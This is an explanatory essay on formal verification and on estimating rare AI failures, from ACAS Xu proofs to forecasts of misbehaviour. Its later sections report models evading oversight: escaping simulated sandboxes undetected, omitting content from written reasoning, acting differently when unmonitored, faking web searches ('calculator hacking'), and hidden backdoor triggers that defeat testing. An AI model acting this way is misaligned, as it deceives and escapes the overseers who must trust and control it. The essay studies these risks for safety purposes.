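| Other aircraft close, ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Four properties about the right advice in a particular region | 1 each | all proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
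| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5. All but one of the counterexamples concerned the same property, which the researchers later decided the networks didn't need to satisfy. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining counterexample showed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

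Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its proofs could be wrong. Exact arithmetic was not used because it would have been at least ten times slower. The researchers monitored and corrected for the rounding errors, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct result.

A larger limitation is that the proofs don't show that an aircraft following the network's advice will stay clear of the other one. Showing this would also require a model of how both aircraft move, like the environment model a shield relies on.

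### Complexity and the relaxed adversary

In his 2018 essay on worst-case guarantees, Christiano named complexity and specification as two obstacles to verification. The complexity obstacle is that it's very hard to prove anything about a model large enough to be interesting.

Since 2017, verification has progressed mostly in proving *local robustness*, which means that no small change to one particular picture changes the label the network gives it. By the mid-2020s, the best tools could do this for some image classifiers with millions of parameters. The ACAS Xu properties are broader, because they cover whole ranges of encounters rather than small changes to a single input. Robustness around every possible input is much harder to prove, since the proof has to compare two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts their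 method to the convolutional networks used for images, and still cites ACAS Xu as the sign that the method could work on real networks. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about how one behaves in general.

Christiano thought complexity might be manageable if developers trained a model to be easier to verify and proved only properties that it satisfies with room to spare. He compared verification to an adversary. One could prove that an ordinary adversary can't succeed by listing every input and showing that the model handles each correctly, but the list would be impossibly long. Verification shortens the proof by allowing the adversary more attacks than are possible in reality. If even this stronger adversary fails, no real input can make the model fail.

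In the two-unit network, *x* lies between −1 and 1, so *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the adversary may choose *a* and *b* separately, even though both depend on *x*. Adding their maximums gives 2, the highest *y* the adversary can reach, which proves that *y* never exceeds 2.5. But the same calculation can't prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5, because the adversary can choose *a* = *b* = 1, which no value of *x* produces. A limit further above the true maximum of *y* is therefore much easier to prove.

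Latent adversarial training also lets its adversary use internal states that no input causes. But a verifier's adversary must be able to reach every state that real inputs can cause, and the verifier must rule out all of the adversary's attacks instead of trying a few.

### Robots trained to carry a guarantee

Training a network so that we can prove a safety property about it can make it perform its task worse. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot to follow a person at a distance of about a metre. A network converted 541 laser distance readings into one of seven commands, such as staying still or driving forward. The safety rule forbade driving forward when something was within 20 centimetres of the robot's front.

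To enforce the rule, they used the interval calculation from the two-unit example. During training, the calculation gave an upper limit on the network's worst error over all the readings the rule covered, and they trained the network to lower that limit. They compared ordinary training with training under three versions of the rule, each covering more situations than the last.

| Situations in which the robot provably won't drive forward | Accuracy on new data | Real-world scenarios completed |
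|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Any one reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Any one reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinarily trained robot was the only one to complete every scenario, but it wasn't safe in the worst case. Specially chosen readings could make its network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The provable networks were immune to this, but the two less strict ones failed some scenarios while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered. The training seems to have worsened their decisions in nearby situations where driving forward was fine. The interval calculation may have contributed, because it makes the networks train against internal states that no laser reading could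 cause.

These results come from one robot in seven scenarios, and later training methods may reduce performance less. The rule was also simple enough for a shield to enforce directly by reading the laser and blocking the forward command. Provable training would be more valuable for rules that are harder to check as the system acts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers could write down rules for the robot and the aircraft, but it's unclear what anyone should prove about a general-purpose AI system. This is Christiano's specification obstacle, which he thought looked at first sight even more like a deal-breaker than complexity. One of his suggestions was to use a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, and to prove that a faster model always behaves acceptably by the slow model's standards. A commenter objected that proving this might require consulting the slow model far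 more often than training does. Christiano replied that the extra computation could be modest if the property was easy to satisfy. He also suggested skipping the specification and giving the relaxed adversary a catastrophe detector that could evaluate its impossible attacks, although this would produce a statistical claim rather than an ordinary proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more direct approach with three parts:

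- A *world model* predicts mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The best argument for this proposal is that tests can't rule out the failures that matter most. Bridge engineers faced a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

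The proposal also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. The verifier can check a proposed plan or program instead of the network that produced it, and reject whatever it can't prove safe. An untrusted AI system can write the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Outsiders can inspect the specification and the world model and argue about them, which they can't do with a network's parameters. Once people have built these parts, they can reuse them for new systems with less work.

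### Objections about the world and about harm

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

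(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If *ε* is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a million steps is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also propose shorter periods of use, monitoring for signs that the model is wrong, and a trusted backup system that can take over.

People are especially hard to predict. A world model could include a set of things a person might do, and the verifier could require an action to be safe in every case, as the cliff shield did with gusts of wind. But the verifier would then approve fewer useful actions. For example, if the model allows for the possibility that any reader might misuse a chemistry lesson, the verifier has to reject the lesson.

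They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

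The other main objection is that nobody has an adequate formal definition of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure might match people's judgement most of the time, but a capable system that optimises for it may find the cases where the two differ.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety require people to formalise what they want, for example as a reward for training. AI systems could help by suggesting specifications and finding situations in which two of them conflict. Engineers can also sometimes define safety for a whole system when they can't define it for the parts. For example, it's much easier to specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian than to specify what counts as correctly recognising one in an image.

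These replies work best for narrow applications. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. The difficulty remains for an assistant that may do almost anything. Even for ACAS Xu, with five inputs and five possible answers, the researchers wrote a property that most of the networks broke and then decided the violations didn't matter.

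### Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, proofs about even fairly simple software took experts a lot of work. For example, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that it took about three person-years to verify CompCert, which translates C code for a processor, and about 20 to verify the operating system kernel seL4. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems could take over much of this work.

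Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows that LLMs now make it practical to prove properties of much more software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks whether software crashes when given huge numbers of varied inputs.

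OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers converted these tests into statements to prove. A test might run a library on a billion inputs, while the corresponding proof covers every input up to 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover them all, since there are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. A one-in-a-trillion crash is no harder to exclude with these proofs than a common one. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

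The proofs are 180 million lines long, about 900 times as long as seL4's, though length is a poor measure of difficulty. A proof checker called Rocq checks them, so people don't have to read them, but people do have to decide whether the statements being proved are the right ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 particular ways of running the libraries on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. If a real computer differs from the models, the guarantee may not hold. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are much more widely used and harder to model.

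Bugs can also lie just outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified program, which revealed two such bugs but no memory errors in the program's own code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing models become the bottleneck. In terms of guaranteed safe AI, the verifier has improved greatly, but the world model and the specification are still difficult.

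Proofs about ordinary programs don't carry over to the behaviour of large neural networks, mainly because the properties we want from those networks are hard to define without a model of people or society. "The program never crashes" has a precise meaning for a processor, so proving it needs no such model. Programmers also usually have reasons for believing that their code works, and a proof can follow those reasons one function at a time. A trained network has no such reasons written into it. When a bug in a program blocks a proof, Claude can often fix a few lines and try again, but nobody knows how to repair a network that precisely.

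A proof also requires the property to be true. Large language models can still be jailbroken, so the claim that a model never gives dangerous help is usually false, and no verifier could prove it.

Software proofs can still make AI systems safer by securing what surrounds the network, such as a shield, the program that applies a filter's decision, or the barrier that keeps an agent off the internet. They can also cover the software that runs the network. Such a proof might show that no prompt can crash a language model, but the model could still answer a prompt with instructions for making a weapon.

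## Estimating failure rates too low to measure by sampling

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never do something catastrophic, but developers may be able to estimate how likely it is. Running a million ordinary tests without a failure doesn't help much with that estimate, because a model that fails once in a billion uses would almost certainly pass them all, as would one that fails once in a trillion.

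Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to tell such models apart without running billions of tests. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research group, and Christiano advised the project. Suppose an input *x* comes from a known distribution *D*, a model *M* turns it into an output, and a program *C* returns 1 if the output is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

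P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*,

when it is too small to measure by random sampling.

The experiments used the output of a particular token (word fragment) as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model scores every token that could come next, and these models always output the one with the highest score. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens and estimated how often the models would output each one. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

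To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually have found no examples of a given token.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method. *Importance sampling*, which Uesato and colleagues used for simulated crashes, tests inputs that are likely to produce the target and reweights the results. One version measures how much each token tends to raise the target's score in each position and draws the helpful tokens more often. Another changes an input one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

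*Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't need an input that produces the target. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any output.

A better version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. Suppose the target wins only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target wins once in 100 million inputs, so 65,536 runs will almost certainly not include an example. But they will include about six or seven unusual values of each part. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The target wins in about 43 of them, which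 gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million.

The estimate assumes the two parts are independent, which doesn't follow from their being uncorrelated. If the unusual values never occur together, the true probability is zero and the estimate is far too high.

For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty was

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

A perfect estimate receives a penalty of 0, an estimate ten times too low receives 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense for catastrophes, where false reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm.

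Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of activation extrapolation. The extrapolation method that fit a bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that changed one token at a time did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

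Wu and Hilton still wanted better extrapolation methods because developers might train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. They could do this if they can calculate how the estimate depends on the model's parameters. With importance sampling, such training is essentially adversarial training, since the estimate comes from inputs that produce the bad output. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. An estimate based on activations can be above zero even when nobody has found a failure.

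As an example where search fails, they describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but it's easy to estimate how often a random input has that hash. The outputs behave like random numbers, so the estimate is one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

Latent adversarial training also avoids having to find an input, but it doesn't show how likely a failure is. A good estimate of a rare output's probability would provide that information, but the experiments so far fall well short of this. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could block it, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve long answers or a series of actions. They suggest having another language model evaluate the output, which would turn a condition such as "the code contains a bug"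 into a program *C*.

### A different winner in 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and found that the search methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's formula gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer who needs an estimate doesn't know the true probabilities.

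Parulekar and Liu used a penalty that stays finite at zero and added *multilevel splitting*, which starts with a collection of artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. It then repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If half survive each round, 30 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion.

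When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the method of recombining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears a catastrophe might prefer that bias, but they can't use an estimate that is always too high to show that a model has become safe enough.

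Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. Their method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of those activations may not correspond to any text.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

One method that works on full-size models uses the randomness in their answers. A model that usually refuses a prompt might still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. It measures how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, even if the model has never failed on it.

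The method estimates the worst elicitation probability among many more prompts than anyone has tested:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, and convert it to a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Fit the line ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b* to the ten highest scores.
3. For *n* prompts, find the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds by setting *S* = 1/*n*. This gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
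4. Convert the score back to a probability, *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. For many underlying distributions, the distribution of the largest value tends towards a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. For some, it tends towards a different shape, so whether the line fits a particular model has to be tested experimentally.

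Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the tenth most dangerous has a probability of one in a million, and the top ten lie on a line. About one prompt in 1,000 is at least as dangerous as the first, and about one in 100 is at least as dangerous as the tenth, which gives *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.5.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
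|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻²·⁷. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures. But if users send 100,000 such prompts once each, the line implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure. Most of that risk comes from prompts other than the worst one, because there are so many of them.

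### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer. This takes much less computation than collecting many answers, because a single run of the model gives the probability of a chosen text.

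They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who sees only one forecast can't tell whether it is close or far off.

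Forecasts were more accurate in more realistic tests. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This may be partly because these probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error. In another test, models with different instructions answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by an average of five percentage points.

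The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but checking that directly would take too much compute. Sampling whole answers also takes a lot of compute when the elicitation probability is tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this by altering a model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then reweighting them.

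### When the tail bends

The forecasts also depend on the test prompts resembling those in use. Suppose that in the invented example one prompt in 100,000 is unusual, such as a request in a rare code, and gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these. The line would then still predict that the worst of a million prompts will get a harmful answer 6.5% of the time, but about ten of the million will each get one 50% of the time. The ten highest scores in the test would fit the line just as well, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from the test.

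In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large errors of this sort with real users' prompts. They measured how likely prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were to make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

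This result is more worrying than the earlier ones because these prompts came from people rather than from one language model with one set of instructions. A varied collection is more likely to contain rare kinds of prompts that behave differently from the rest.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts of its failure rate become more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group for fitting the line and a large group for checking it, then train the model to reduce the line's error. They let training lower a prompt's risk score but not raise it, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also reduced the worst-case risk.

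This could make forecasts more useful for the kinds of prompt in the training set. It can't straighten any part of the tail that contains no training prompts, so the developer still has to find examples of those unusual prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

AI companies can make their tests resemble real use by taking the prompts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

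Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. These are five of the results for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
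| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues revised these forecasts after the release but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected some errors in the analysis. Across several releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare the replays with OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%.

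But overall, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 of 11. That second result is encouraging, because a developer mainly needs a forecast when the rate has changed, but the sample is small.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

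Copying the product is harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, giving it the original code and records of earlier tool calls. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

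Outsiders can make similar estimates by replaying public conversations. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. Independent auditors can use this method to roughly check a company's figures.

Even so, these forecasts cover fairly common misbehaviour. The check of GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 replies and could reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. A developer could estimate an elicitation probability for every replayed conversation and extrapolate from those estimates, but the forecast would again depend on the trend in the tail continuing beyond the observed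 data.

### Misbehaviour that graders miss

A forecast can include only the failures that somebody recognises. Suppose graders catch 90% of an old model's deceptive replies but only 30% of a new model's. If the true rate doubles between the two models, from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies, the measured rate falls from 9 to 6, so the new model looks safer.

If the same graders measured the real conversations after release, they would miss the same 70%, and the forecast would look accurate despite the mistake. This is a serious gap in otherwise careful experiments such as OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues note that recognising deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intentions.

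That reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Developers commonly use one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

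According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

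AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figures measure how well the model can escape undetected when told to, not how often it would try otherwise.

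A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can also make a forecast too low. In Jones and colleagues' method, this would lower the scores that determine the line, so every forecast from it could be wrong. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it identified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests and labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. However, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when nobody is monitoring them, and a replay can't reproduce that condition.

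### Why a hidden trigger defeats extrapolation

Suppose two models give every answer with the same probability unless the prompt contains a secret tag, and one of them misbehaves whenever the tag appears, like the models in *Sleeper Agents*. If no test prompt contains the tag, every test prompt has the same elicitation probability in both models, so the fitted lines and forecasts are identical even though only one model is safe. More test prompts won't help unless one of them contains the tag, and fitting a better curve won't help either.

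If a trigger is loosely defined, sampling might find some evidence of it. In *Sleeper Agents*, the model gave hostile answers to some prompts without the trigger tag, which would have raised the forecast failure rate. Adversarial training removed only those answers, so it would have lowered the forecast even though the model still gave hostile answers when the tag was present.

Replayed conversations can also miss failures because they come from the past. If a model fails only after seeing news of a public event that happens after its release, no conversation from before the event can contain real news of it.

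Wu and Hilton suggest testing for hidden aims with a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. This distribution would include the trigger, but might give it an extremely small probability. If the trigger is one of the prime factors of RSA-2048, a random string of the right length matches it less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The methods described above have been accurate, at best, for probabilities down to about one in a billion.

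Extrapolating from activations doesn't avoid this problem if the method learns about the activations only from samples. For example, the activation that detects the factors in the RSA model would be 0 in every sample, so a distribution fitted to the samples gives no reason to expect any other value.

A method that worked from the model's parameters could, in principle, account for the trigger without sampling it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which Christiano co-wrote, describes how to estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on any inputs. Parulekar and Liu note that this can beat random sampling even for some rare events. But the results cover simple networks with random parameters, while a backdoor is a specific mechanism that training or an attacker has put into the parameters.
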